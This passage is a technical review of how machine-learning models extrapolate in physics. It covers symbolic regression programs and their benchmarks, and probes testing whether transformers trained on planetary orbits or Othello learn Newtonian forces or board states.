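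In *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026) instead extrapolate in repeated steps. Their model predicts the temperature of a heated rod at the next moment outside the training data. They adjust the method until the prediction matches the exact solution, add the prediction to the training data and repeat. Beyond the region with known answers, they continue the trends in those adjustments without any check. They attribute the failures of standard networks partly to a poor choice of coordinates. The networks received time as an input, but the depth heat reaches in a solid is proportional to the square root of time.

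### Whether the analyst supplied the law

A sceptic could argue that choosing the logarithms was the difficult part, so the analyst deserves the credit rather than the learner. An experiment by Xu and colleagues strengthens this objection. They trained a network to predict how bodies move under gravity, and it extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. It did better once they supplied, for each pair of bodies, the mass of the attracting body times the vector toward it, divided by the cube of the distance, which is Newton's law of gravity without its constant. They point out that this adds no information, because it follows from inputs the network already had. Supplying it still gave the network the theory, which was the hard part to choose.

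The objection is weaker for the exoplanets. Taking logarithms commits the analyst to a power law, but the exponents were fitted to the data. The data could also have shown that a power law was wrong. When Aguilar and colleagues fitted one to data from an exponential curve, the error was 3.1% in range and 99.8% out of range. The choice of variables also mattered, since replacing the star's mass with its radius or temperature raised linear regression's out-of-range error from 3.8% to 16.3% or 17.3%. The accurate extrapolation is therefore evidence for the analyst's assumption, but the regression supplied only the constants.

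Even that evidence has a weakness, because astronomers usually measure a planet's period directly and calculate the size of its orbit from Kepler's law and an estimate of the star's mass. Much of the catalogue therefore obeys the law by construction, and the regression partly recovered the formula used to calculate the orbit sizes.

The fitted formula is also not the mechanism. If a star suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape. Newton's laws predict the escape, but the formula, given the old orbit and the new mass, returns a period 41% longer. The formula therefore passes the test on wide orbits without having recovered the mechanism.

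Some methods rely less on the analyst's choices. Shen and Meinshausen note that analysts usually use knowledge of the field to pick a transformation such as the logarithm, and they designed engression to learn one from the data. In the chemistry experiment, SINDy received only the raw concentrations and a list of polynomial terms, and it found the correct three-term equation. On the raw exoplanet data its error was 165.2%, because no polynomial in a and M equals a^1.5 · M^−0.5.

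## Equation-discovery programs scored outside the range of their data

SINDy needs a fixed list of terms, but other *symbolic regression* programs search for the form of a formula as well as its constants. People can read the resulting formula and evaluate it at any input, and researchers often hope it will stay accurate far from the data. Some researchers also use these programs to summarise another model's behaviour, such as the forces implied by a transformer's predictions of orbits.

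### From four readings to a formula

Most programs store a formula as an *expression tree*, in which each operation branches into the things it acts on. The formula

T = 20 + 70 exp(−0.05t)

has a plus sign at the top, with 20 on one branch and 70 × exp(−0.05t) on the other. The tree has eight nodes, one for each operation, constant and variable. By Newton's law of cooling, this formula gives the temperature of a cup of coffee t minutes after someone leaves it at 90 °C in a 20 °C room.

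Suppose a program receives only four readings: 90.0 °C at the start, then 62.5, 45.8 and 35.6 °C at ten-minute intervals.

1. It tries a straight line, c₀ + c₁t. The best fit, 85.4 − 1.8t, is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, by about 4 to 5 degrees.
2. It makes many random changes to the tree. One of them replaces t with exp(−c₂t). Refitting gives the constants 20, 70 and 0.05, with almost no error left.
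3. It compares this formula with others that fit as well. A cubic polynomial also passes through all four points, but its tree has 17 nodes, so a penalty on size favours the exponential.

The exponential and cubic cooling curves stay within about 0.1 °C of each other for the first half hour. After an hour, the exponential predicts 23.5 °C and the cubic predicts about 1 °C, far colder than the room. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) shows the same failure for a polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes of cooling. A formula found by the program PySR extrapolated better.

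PySR, which Miles Cranmer described in 2023, uses an evolutionary search. It keeps several populations of trees, randomly changes them, swaps branches between them and favours those with low error for their size. SINDy instead fits the coefficients of all its listed terms by regression and sets most of them to zero.

A third method, LLM-SR, uses a language model to propose equation forms. The model takes a description of the variables and writes a *skeleton*, a formula with its constants left blank, as a short computer program. A numerical optimiser fits the constants to the data, and some of the best skeletons so far go into the model's next prompt.

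The model does better if it is shown where a formula fails as well as how badly. *Deliberate Evolution* (Pang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the true formula, without its constants, is sin(t) + xt + x³. The search had reached xt + x³, with a mean squared error of 0.44. A diagnostic tool showed that the remaining errors were correlated with sin(t), so the model added that term and the error fell to about 10⁻¹¹. Without this information, the model added x² and the error fell only to 0.12.

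### Why famous equations are a poor test

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used evolutionary search to find conservation laws in recordings of swinging pendulums. In 2016 Georg Martius and Christoph Lampert designed a neural network for extrapolation. Its units compute sines, cosines and products, and a penalty removes most of the connections, so the trained network can be read as a formula. Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published AI Feynman in 2020. The program looks for symmetries that split a problem into smaller ones, and they tested it on formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures.

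SRBench, a 2021 benchmark, let researchers compare many equation-discovery programs on the same data. Kahlmeyer and colleagues note that comparisons with newer programs became unfair once the benchmark's formulas were public. Language models made this problem worse, because their training data probably includes the famous equations. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-SRBench* that a small language model's error on the Feynman formulas dropped suddenly within its first few attempts, which suggests recall. The variable names alone can be enough for a model to retrieve the formula.

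LLM-SRBench has 239 problems that are harder to answer from memory. The first 111 rearrange known equations. For example, the energy of an oscillator,

E = ¼ m(ω² + ω₀²)x²,

becomes a problem about its mass, m = 4E / ((ω² + ω₀²)x²). Shojaee and colleagues removed any rearrangement that a language model could produce without seeing data. The other 128 problems add an invented term to familiar ones. One chemistry problem has the reaction rate

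−kA² + k_z A² / (βA⁴ + 1),

where A is a concentration. The first term is standard chemistry, and the second is invented. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, proposed the terms, and two experts checked that the results were plausible.

The benchmark reports three main scores:

- In-range error is the sum of the squared misses divided by the sum of the squared deviations of the true values from their mean. A perfect formula scores 0, and always predicting the mean scores 1.
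- Out-of-range error is the same quantity for test points beyond the training range. Only the 128 synthetic problems have such points.
- Symbolic accuracy is the share of problems for which the discovered formula has the same structure as the true one, whatever its constants.

There is also a numeric accuracy score, which counts a problem as solved if every test prediction is within 10% of the true value.

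Comparing equations' structures is harder than comparing their text, because equations that are written differently can be nearly the same function. *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025) lists two programs' answers to one problem: e^(1.2x₃) + sin(x₀ + x₁x₂) and 0.999e^(1.2x₃) − sin(x₀ + x₁x₂ + 9.42). These are nearly identical because 9.42 is about 3π, and shifting a sine by 3π reverses its sign. Shojaee and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o as a judge, and it agreed with human reviewers on 123 of 130 problems. *LLM-ACES* (2026) reports 98.4% agreement for a newer judge, Claude Opus 4.6.

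The out-of-range test extends only slightly past the training range. For problems that evolve over time, Shojaee and colleagues generated 5,000 evenly spaced points between t = 0 and t = 60 and kept the last 500 for this test. The farthest test time is 1.11 times the largest training time, compared with a factor of 2 in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* and 40 for the exoplanets. A formula could pass this test and still fail soon after t = 60.

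### Results from 2025 and 2026

The table shows Shojaee and colleagues' results. The second column gives the best symbolic accuracy of any method that used a language model, and the last two columns give PySR's scores.

| Problem group | Best symbolic accuracy with a language model | PySR, symbolic accuracy | PySR, numeric accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged physics equations | 31.5% | 8.1% | 56.8% |
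| Synthetic chemistry | 11.1% | 0% | 41.7% |
| Synthetic biology | 25.3% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Synthetic physics | 9.9% | 4.5% | 29.6% |
| Synthetic materials science | 28.1% | 0% | 68.0% |

In materials science, PySR predicted accurately on about two thirds of the problems without finding the right structure once.

Numeric accuracy has since risen sharply. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (Li, 2026) collected 100 independent proposals from a language model, broke them into terms and searched for the set of at most six terms that best fit the training data. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, this method reached a numeric accuracy of 73.2% on the whole benchmark, up from a previous best of 49.2% with that model. With the much stronger DeepSeek-V4, it reached 77.0%. Asking the model to improve good formulas was no better than asking for new ones, with median out-of-range errors of 0.045 and 0.049.

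Accuracy on the synthetic problems still dropped outside the training range. Li's method with the small model was accurate on 95.3% of them in range and 71.9% out of range. On the materials problems, it was accurate on 100% both in and out of range.

Pang and colleagues found larger failures in chemistry. Their method's error was about 0.0002 in range and about 10 out of range, which is ten times the squared error of always guessing the mean. Some rival methods had errors above five million. Li's median out-of-range error across the synthetic problems was 0.000016, so scores this large probably come from a few formulas that diverge. On real measurements of stretched aluminium, the error of Pang and colleagues' method rose from 0.11 in range to 0.30 out of range, while LLM-SR's rose from 0.14 to 0.63.

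Two papers from autumn 2026 look more closely at the structure of the discovered equations. *L2G-SR* (2026) measures how many edits would turn a discovered expression tree into the true one, and its method's trees needed the fewest on average in every group of problems. In *SymbolicLM*, Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 160,000 generated equations, and it found the exact skeleton for 58.0% of the Feynman formulas in SRBench. Language models may remember these famous equations, so this score is weaker evidence of discovery than the same score on LLM-SRBench would be.

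### Good predictions from the wrong formula

Researchers disagree about whether out-of-range error can be used as a measure of structural accuracy. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) treats low out-of-range error as a practical sign that a program has found the true formula. Shojaee and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two scores across methods and language models, but a correlation across methods does not show that any particular formula is right.

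Kahlmeyer and colleagues object that test data outside the training range may not distinguish two formulas, such as x² and x² + log x. The logarithm contributes about 15% of the total at x = 2, about 2% at x = 10, and less than 0.05% at x = 100. In this case, testing farther out makes the missing term harder to detect, even though that term could matter scientifically. The researchers therefore score programs on whether they recover known formulas.

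A population problem from Cham, Tama and Wang (2026), in *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, shows how a wrong formula can pass. The true growth rate, with rounded constants, is

0.173P(1 − P/48.5) + 0.173P / (1 + exp(−1.52(P − 0.92))),

where P is the population. The second term contains an S-shaped switch that turns on as P passes 0.92. After 101 rounds of proposals, the program's best formula was

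c₀ + c₁P^c₂ + c₃P^c₄ + C/(c₈ + t^c₉),

where C is a constant. It has no switch, and it has a term in time t that the true equation lacks. None of the other formulas the program kept had the right structure either. Yet the error was 10⁻⁸ in range and 0.0007 out of range, and every out-of-range prediction was within 10% of the truth.

The formula could succeed because the switch hardly matters in large populations. Above P = 5, the switch's value is more than 0.99, and the true growth rate is almost exactly 0.346P − 0.00356P², which a sum of two powers of P can match. At P = 0.5, however, the switch's value is only about a third, and the two-power expression overstates the true growth by about 49%. Cutting the population to 0.5 would reveal this error, but extrapolating to later times would not if the population stayed large.

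Formulas often predict accurately outside the training range without matching the true function. Cham and colleagues' most accurate method had a median out-of-range error of 0.00006, but its top formula matched the true function on only 12 of 104 problems. Li's results suggest that this happens because the data constrain the sum of the terms much more tightly than the individual terms. Many sets of terms fit the training data almost equally well, and a score for each term's contribution was no better than chance at picking out the true terms.

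### The right structure with a slightly wrong constant

Symbolic accuracy does not depend on the values of constants, so a formula that extrapolates badly can get a perfect score. For example, a program trained on x from 0 to 5 might return y = 1/(9.9 − x) when the true relation is y = 1/(10 − x).

| x | True value | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.204 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
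| 9.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 9.95 | 20 | −20 |

The constant is 1% too low. Inside the training range the prediction is at most about 2% too high, but at x = 9.8 it is twice the true value, and at 9.95 it has the wrong sign. Both values of x are within twice the training range. In the fitted version of Kepler's law, the effect of a small error in the exponent grew slowly with distance. Here the formula divides by a number that is close to zero near these values of x, so a small error in that number has a large effect.

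A useful report would give both the out-of-range error and the symbolic accuracy, along with the uncertainty in each constant. Readers who saw only the error would think the program had failed to find the law, while those who saw only the symbolic accuracy would not know that the formula is unsafe to use near x = 10.

### Detecting an unreliable equation before using it

Most equation-discovery systems return their best formula and discard the others. Cham and colleagues keep the others and use their disagreement as a warning. Their method works as follows:

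1. A language model proposes eight skeletons per call, for up to 1,000 candidates. It sees descriptions of the variables and, in the most accurate version, an automatic summary of how earlier formulas went wrong.
2. The program fits each candidate's constants to 3,200 data points and keeps the 24 with the best scores for fit and size.
3. At each input x, it measures the spread S(x) of these formulas' predictions around the main prediction, which usually comes almost entirely from the best formula.
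4. On 800 other points from inside the training range, it divides each prediction error by S(x). It then finds the number q that about 90% of these ratios do not exceed.
5. For a new input, it reports the main prediction plus or minus q × S(x).

The usual alternative, *split conformal prediction*, finds one error margin that covers about 90% of the 800 points and uses it everywhere. Both methods guarantee 90% coverage on average for new data of the same kind, but not outside the training range. The structural interval can widen there if the formulas diverge.

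Cham and colleagues tested this on 109 synthetic problems from LLM-SRBench. The table gives the number of problems on which the intervals contained at least 88% of the out-of-range values. The main predictions were the same in both columns.

| Source of the formulas | Fixed-width intervals | Structural intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Cham and colleagues' search, with error summaries | 58 | 100 |
| Cham and colleagues' search, without them | 63 | 91 |
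| LLM-SR, best 24 formulas | 58 | 94 |
| SINDy, fitted repeatedly to resampled data | 28 | 68 |

The improvement for LLM-SR and SINDy matters most because Cham and colleagues did not design those searches. It suggests that the formulas these searches discard already contain useful information about where a prediction is risky.

The intervals can become very wide. On the population problem, they averaged about 1,900 times wider out of range than in range, although the predictions there were good. Cham and colleagues also used a score that penalises both width and misses. The structural intervals did better on this score with error summaries and slightly worse without them, but neither difference was statistically significant. Having a second language model guide the search using the evidence of disagreement did not help either.

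A wide interval shows that the surviving formulas make different predictions, but not that the best one is wrong. A narrow interval is also weak evidence if all the formulas share a mistake, such as a missing threshold or switch, which the method cannot detect. In one biology problem, the five highest-weighted formulas were the same function written in five ways, so their agreement added no evidence. The test also uses the benchmark's short extrapolation distance, so its results provide little evidence about inputs many times beyond the training range.

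### Whether a short formula is likelier to be the mechanism

One argument for short formulas is that they are unlikely to fit ten precise readings by chance, because there are far fewer short formulas than possible sets of readings. With 12 symbols, there are at most 12⁸, or about 430 million, formulas with eight nodes. Allowing each formula three constants with 100 possible values each brings the total to about 4 × 10¹⁴. Ten readings with 100 distinguishable values each can come out in 10²⁰ ways, so random readings would match one of these formulas at most about four times in a million.

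This argument rules out chance, but the main alternative is usually another orderly formula. The cooling exponential and the cubic both describe a real regularity in the four readings. Preferring the exponential also requires assuming that natural processes tend to follow formulas that are short when written with the program's own operations.

That list of operations determines which formulas count as short, as with the sine and its polynomial. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that PySR did better on physics than on chemistry because physics formulas match its operations more closely. One chemistry problem contains the term cos(log(A + 1)), which a program can write briefly if it has cosines and logarithms but can't write at all if it has neither.

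The benchmark evidence for preferring simpler formulas is mixed. Li found that allowing more complicated combinations made formulas about eight times longer without improving their accuracy on held-out data, which supports a limit on length. But in Cham and colleagues' experiments, the second language model led to simpler formulas that were no more likely to match the true function. Many of the benchmark's equations contain terms that a language model invented to be unfamiliar, so they are a poor guide to how simple real laws are. Among the radiation formulas of 1900, Wien's was shorter than Planck's but failed at long wavelengths.

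A length penalty also has little influence when there are many precise data points. On the population problem, the winning formula had ten constants and a rival had seven. The standard penalty for the three extra constants was about 12 points, but the winner led by more than 8,800, so the program chose it almost entirely for its fit inside the training range.

Outside knowledge, such as the units of the variables, can be a better reason than a formula's length for choosing its operations. Pang and colleagues check that a formula's units are consistent, and Yao and colleagues give no reward during training to formulas that fail such a check. These checks exclude some accurate but physically meaningless formulas, though many wrong formulas have consistent units.

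An experiment can test a proposed relation more directly. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026) used a language model and regression to find formulas in genomic data. One formula linked DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, to pausing by the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. They then treated cells in the laboratory, sequenced them, and found support for the link.

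## Transformers trained on planetary orbits, and whether they use Newton's law

A neural network that forecasts orbits doesn't provide a formula that shows how it makes its predictions. It might calculate the star's pull at each moment and use it to update the planet's motion, as Newton's laws prescribe. Or it might fit an ellipse to the planet's earlier positions and continue along the curve, which requires only Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses. Both methods predict the same path if nothing disturbs the planet, so accurate forecasts of undisturbed orbits can't show which one the network uses.

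Since 2025, several research groups have tried to find out which method a *transformer* uses. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, receive a sequence of items called tokens and predict what comes next. The researchers ask whether training on this task gives the network a *world model*, a representation of a system's state and the rules by which it changes.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

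In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system had a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and between one and ten planets, on orbits with semi-major axes of 0.3 to 42 AU. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other. The network received only positions, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins. On new systems, its R², the share of the variation that its predictions account for, was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

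The researchers then *fine-tuned* the network, which means training it a little further on a new task. A small dataset leaves the answers for most inputs open, so the way a network fills the gaps reveals its inductive bias. A network with a Newtonian world model should prefer answers that depend on positions, velocities and masses. Vafa and colleagues call their test an *inductive bias probe*, and it has five steps:

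1. Choose a world model to test for. It assigns a state to every input, such as the planet's position and velocity and the two masses.
2. Make up a small dataset whose outputs depend only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with many made-up datasets, starting from the original network each time.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the datasets.

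If there are finitely many states and every output is 0 or 1, the comparison gives two scores. *Respecting state* is high when inputs with the same state get the same prediction. *Distinguishing state* is high when inputs with different states often get different predictions. A network that always predicted 1 would get a perfect score for respecting state but the lowest possible score for distinguishing state, so both scores are necessary.

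In one of the paper's simpler tasks, for example, a marker starts at the left end of a line of five positions and moves left, moves right or stays put. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they have the same state. The researchers toss a coin to label each position 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences, and repeat the process with new coin tosses. If the fine-tuned network's output depends only on the final position, these two sequences get the same label in every repetition. Sequences that end at different positions get different labels about half the time, and a network that matches this rate scores 1 for distinguishing state.

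For orbits, the made-up outputs were linear functions of the Newtonian state. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 such datasets of 100 examples each. The fine-tuned transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

They also tested gravity directly. They fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet of our own solar system, and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor. In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, they used the equation-discovery program PySR to summarise the predicted force as a formula. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of planet and star and r is the distance between them. PySR returned a different formula for each of five samples of systems,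 which the paper calls galaxies. Three of them were

- cos(cos(2.19m₁)),
- sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁),
- cos(cos(exp(m₂))).

Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance at all.

There were enough labels to reveal the law. A simple method, given the true state, predicted forces well by averaging those at the two most similar labelled points, and PySR recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. The test also did not require far extrapolation, because the fine-tuning data included two points from every test system and the researchers scored only points whose states were close to labelled ones.

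The five formulas show that the fine-tuned network did not follow Newton's law, but not that it contained five laws of its own. All five describe the predictions of that one network. If those predictions follow no short formula, PySR will return a poor approximation, and a different one for each sample.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and ten true forces, without telling the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. Much stronger models have since replaced these three, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

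### Othello, where the legal moves matter more than the board

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Researchers often use it to look for world models because a list of moves determines the exact state of the board without describing it. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network only on lists of moves from 20 million games. More than 99% of the moves that the networks rated most likely were legal.

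The table compares networks trained on move sequences before fine-tuning with networks fine-tuned from random weights. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time.

| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random start | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
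| LSTM, random start | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

In Othello, training on millions of games did not improve the transformer's score for respecting state and lowered its score for distinguishing states. Vafa and colleagues found that part of the reason is that the transformer was much more likely to confuse different boards if they allowed the same next moves (it scored 0.458 for distinguishing these boards and 0.625 for distinguishing boards with different legal moves). Predicting the next move requires only enough information about the board to work out which moves are legal. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew one that was wrong in places but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

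Another result in the same paper makes the low scores harder to interpret. When judging which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one with a random start. It had clearly learned a lot about the board from the games, although its two scores were no better than the other transformer's.

### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it is meant to measure

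A researcher can also look for a quantity without changing the network. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict the quantity from the network's internal activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses a weighted sum of that activity. The researcher fits the weights on some inputs and checks them on others. The inductive bias probe retrains the network, so it is not a probe in this sense.

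Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the retraining caused the failure on forces. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of obtaining the force, using 50 test sets with conditions outside the original training range.

| Method | Average error | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 65.2% | 0.45 |
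| Linear probe on the frozen network | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 81.5% | 0.05 |

Information about force was therefore much easier to recover from the frozen network than from its inputs, and fine-tuning made it harder to recover. Internò and colleagues suggest this happened because every star in their copy of the fine-tuning data had a mass of exactly 1, so the network could reduce its error on this narrow set by relying on constants. In the parts of the network that changed most, the traces of speed and distance became weaker while the trace of mass did not.

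Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In another of their experiments, networks had failed to learn to predict simulated supernova explosions, and a linear probe for the energy of the gas was off by 140%. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%. The network had learned the new task during fine-tuning, so the lower error was not evidence of what it had learned before.

This reply is convincing about the solar-system test, but only partly convincing about the rest. The narrow range of star masses can't explain the failure on 10,000 simulated systems, because Vafa and colleagues drew those stars from the full range of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Internò and colleagues also chose which layer to probe by comparing results on the 50 test sets, which inflates the score of 0.91. And their networks may encode only part of Newton's law. A formula fitted to the probe's output had a 1/r²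 term plus a separate term that depended on the distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r².

The inductive bias scores also depend on the details of the fine-tuning. Reducing the number of Othello examples from 500 to 10 raised the transformer's score for respecting state from 0.578 to 0.862 and lowered its score for distinguishing states from 0.853 to 0.363. Vafa and colleagues could answer that people normally use such networks by adapting them to new tasks, so their behaviour after adaptation is what matters. That is a good reason to run the test, but the result then describes the network and the fine-tuning method together. A bad score is a warning against adapting the network in that way, but the network may still have learned what the test was looking for before it was fine-tuned.

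Frozen probes have a related weakness when researchers follow a network through training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that the score of a probe fitted to a language model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as the model trained further on coding tasks. When the probe was refitted at each stage, its score fell only to 0.792. About half of the apparent loss therefore came from a mismatch between the old probe and the changed network.

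### How the coordinates and the length of the context changed the result

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic problem in how the original network represented position. The network represented each bin, about 0.014 AU wide, by a list of 768 numbers. These numbers started out random, so two neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than two on opposite sides of the solar system. The network had to learn from the data which bins were close together, and it did so imperfectly. A linear probe trained to read the coordinates from these lists reached an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit turned into loose clouds. The network therefore couldn't measure distance accurately, which it would need to do to apply an inverse-square law accurately.

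In small experiments on waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error of this map, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much training data to keep the error the same. Using fewer bins improves the map but makes the positions coarser.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the difficulty to small errors that grow when a network uses its own predictions as inputs, until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. They added random noise to the earlier positions during training so the network learned to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than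 bins at every training set size they tried.

This repaired the network's map of space, but the network still did not represent force precisely. How precisely it represented force depended on the *context*, the number of past positions the network can use. The table gives R² for linear probes of two kinds of quantity.

| Context | Force | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
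| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it. With two, it has too little information to fit an ellipse that way and has to work from the planet's current motion. For a short time step Δt, Newtonian motion gives

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² a(t),

where r is the planet's position relative to the star and a is its acceleration, −GMr/|r|³. The first two terms continue the planet in a straight line at constant speed. To predict the curve, the network must supply the third term, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

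The long-context network made better long-range forecasts because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Judging the networks by how far ahead they could forecast an undisturbed orbit would therefore have favored the one with the worse representation of force. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the force-based network would extrapolate better to conditions very different from its training data, but they did not test this.

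### What a successful force probe leaves open

The score of 0.999 is less surprising once the equation above is rearranged. The acceleration is approximately

[r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt²,

a weighted sum of the two input positions and the predicted one. If all three are present in a layer, a linear probe can combine them into a force, however the network arrived at its prediction. Accurate forecasts from two positions therefore go a long way toward guaranteeing a good force probe. The comparison between the two contexts is more informative, since both networks forecast well but only one made the force easy to read with precision.

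Liu and colleagues set GM to 1 for every orbit, so the force per unit of planet mass was always the same function of position. A probe therefore could not tell whether the network represented gravity as depending on the star's mass, which never varied.

Probe results depend on how researchers describe the quantity they are looking for. Vafa and colleagues point out that probes of Othello networks gave different results when researchers labelled discs by colour than when they labelled them by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. A failed probe may mean only that the description was wrong, or that the network stores the quantity in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. More flexible probes can extract it, but they are also more able to compute the quantity themselves. Comparing a probe's score with the score of a probe trained on the raw inputs, as Internò and colleagues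 did, helps to separate the network's contribution from the probe's.

A reliable probe shows that a network contains certain information, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test for use by changing the information and checking whether the output changes to match. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes such a test for networks that solve a cube puzzle. The experimenters used linear probes to replace the network's representation of the current cube with that of another cube, which was equally far from the solution but shared no good next move with the first. They counted the replacement as successful if the network then output a good move for the other cube. It succeeded more often in networks explicitly trained on the state of the cube, which suggests that those networks relied more on the representation. An equivalent test for orbits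 would replace the network's representation of the force and check whether the planet's predicted path bends by the right amount.

### A test with half a star

Forecasts can distinguish a network that uses forces from one that continues a curve if something other than the planet's position changes. For example, the star could suddenly lose half its mass, the case in which the fitted version of Kepler's third law failed. If the planet is moving in a circle and the loss does not push it, the two networks should give different forecasts.

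On a circle of radius r around a star of mass M, the planet's speed v satisfies v² = GM/r. Its speed and position are the same just after the change, but the mass is now M/2. Its energy per unit of mass is

v²/2 − G(M/2)/r = GM/(2r) − GM/(2r) = 0.

Zero energy is the exact boundary between orbits that return and paths that escape, and a planet with zero energy follows a parabola. A network that continues the old curve predicts the same circle as before. For a planet that starts 1 AU from a star like the Sun, the distances are:

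| Time after the change | Force model | Curve continuer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.07 AU | 1 AU |
| 3 months | 1.46 AU | 1 AU |
| 6 months | 2.24 AU | 1 AU |
| 1 year | 3.72 AU | 1 AU |

A network can pass only if it can detect the change in the star's mass. The two-position network of Liu and colleagues would also continue the circle, because two positions give the planet's place and velocity but not the star's mass, which was always the same in training. This failure would show that the network's representation of force doesn't include the star's mass, but it wouldn't show that the network lacks such a representation. A fair test needs a network that trained on stars of different masses and either receives the mass as an input or has at least three positions from after the change, from which it can estimate the acceleration and so the new mass.

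Halving the star's mass also mixes intervention with extrapolation, because the planet would then follow a parabola and the network was trained only on closed orbits. Cutting the mass by only a fifth avoids this. The planet then moves onto an ellipse with an eccentricity of 0.25 (0 is a circle, and values closer to 1 are more elongated). It reaches 1.67 AU at its farthest point and takes about 1.72 years to complete an orbit. The new star mass and the new orbit both lie inside the training range of Vafa and colleagues, so only the sudden change is new. A curve continuer would still predict the old circle. Because this version requires almost no extrapolation, a failure would be easier to interpret.

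### Changed orbits and heavier stars

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested whether physical knowledge added during training helps under changed conditions. They trained transformers of about the same size as the original on 100,000 systems with one planet each. One version also had to report the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Other versions predicted positions relative to the star. Some of these also had either a component that proposes each movement from the distances and relative motions of the bodies, or a training task about how the network's representation of a body changes from one step to the next.

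Most of these additions improved forecasts in familiar conditions. Over five training runs, reporting angular momentum cut the average squared error from 0.86 to 0.14 AU². Conservation may not have been the reason, because a comparison quantity that does not stay constant worked better than angular momentum in two of the five runs. When the networks also received velocities and masses, the version with angular momentum had a lower average error in only three of twelve test conditions.

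The researchers changed both the shape of the orbit and the mass of the star, but only the change in mass was extrapolation. The eccentricities tested, 0.45 and 0.75, lie inside the training range, although 0.75 is about 2.8 standard deviations above the training average. The training stars had at most 0.0101 solar masses, so a star like the Sun is about 100 times heavier than the heaviest of them. The next table gives squared errors in AU², over 64 steps for the eccentricity test and 128 for the original test.

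| Network | Original test | Eccentricity 0.75 | New comparison group | Heavier stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 1.63 | 119 | 120 |
| Relative positions, with time task | 0.14 | 0.76 | 120 | 123 |
| With distance component | 0.06 | 1.05 | 100 | 12,042 |
| With distance component and time task | 0.14 | 1.34 | 124 | 16,215 |

The component that helped most in the original test did very badly with heavier stars, where its error was over 100 times its error on the new comparison group. The first two networks did about equally badly on the heavier stars and on the comparison group, whose stars were not chosen to be heavier, so their errors can't be attributed to stellar mass.

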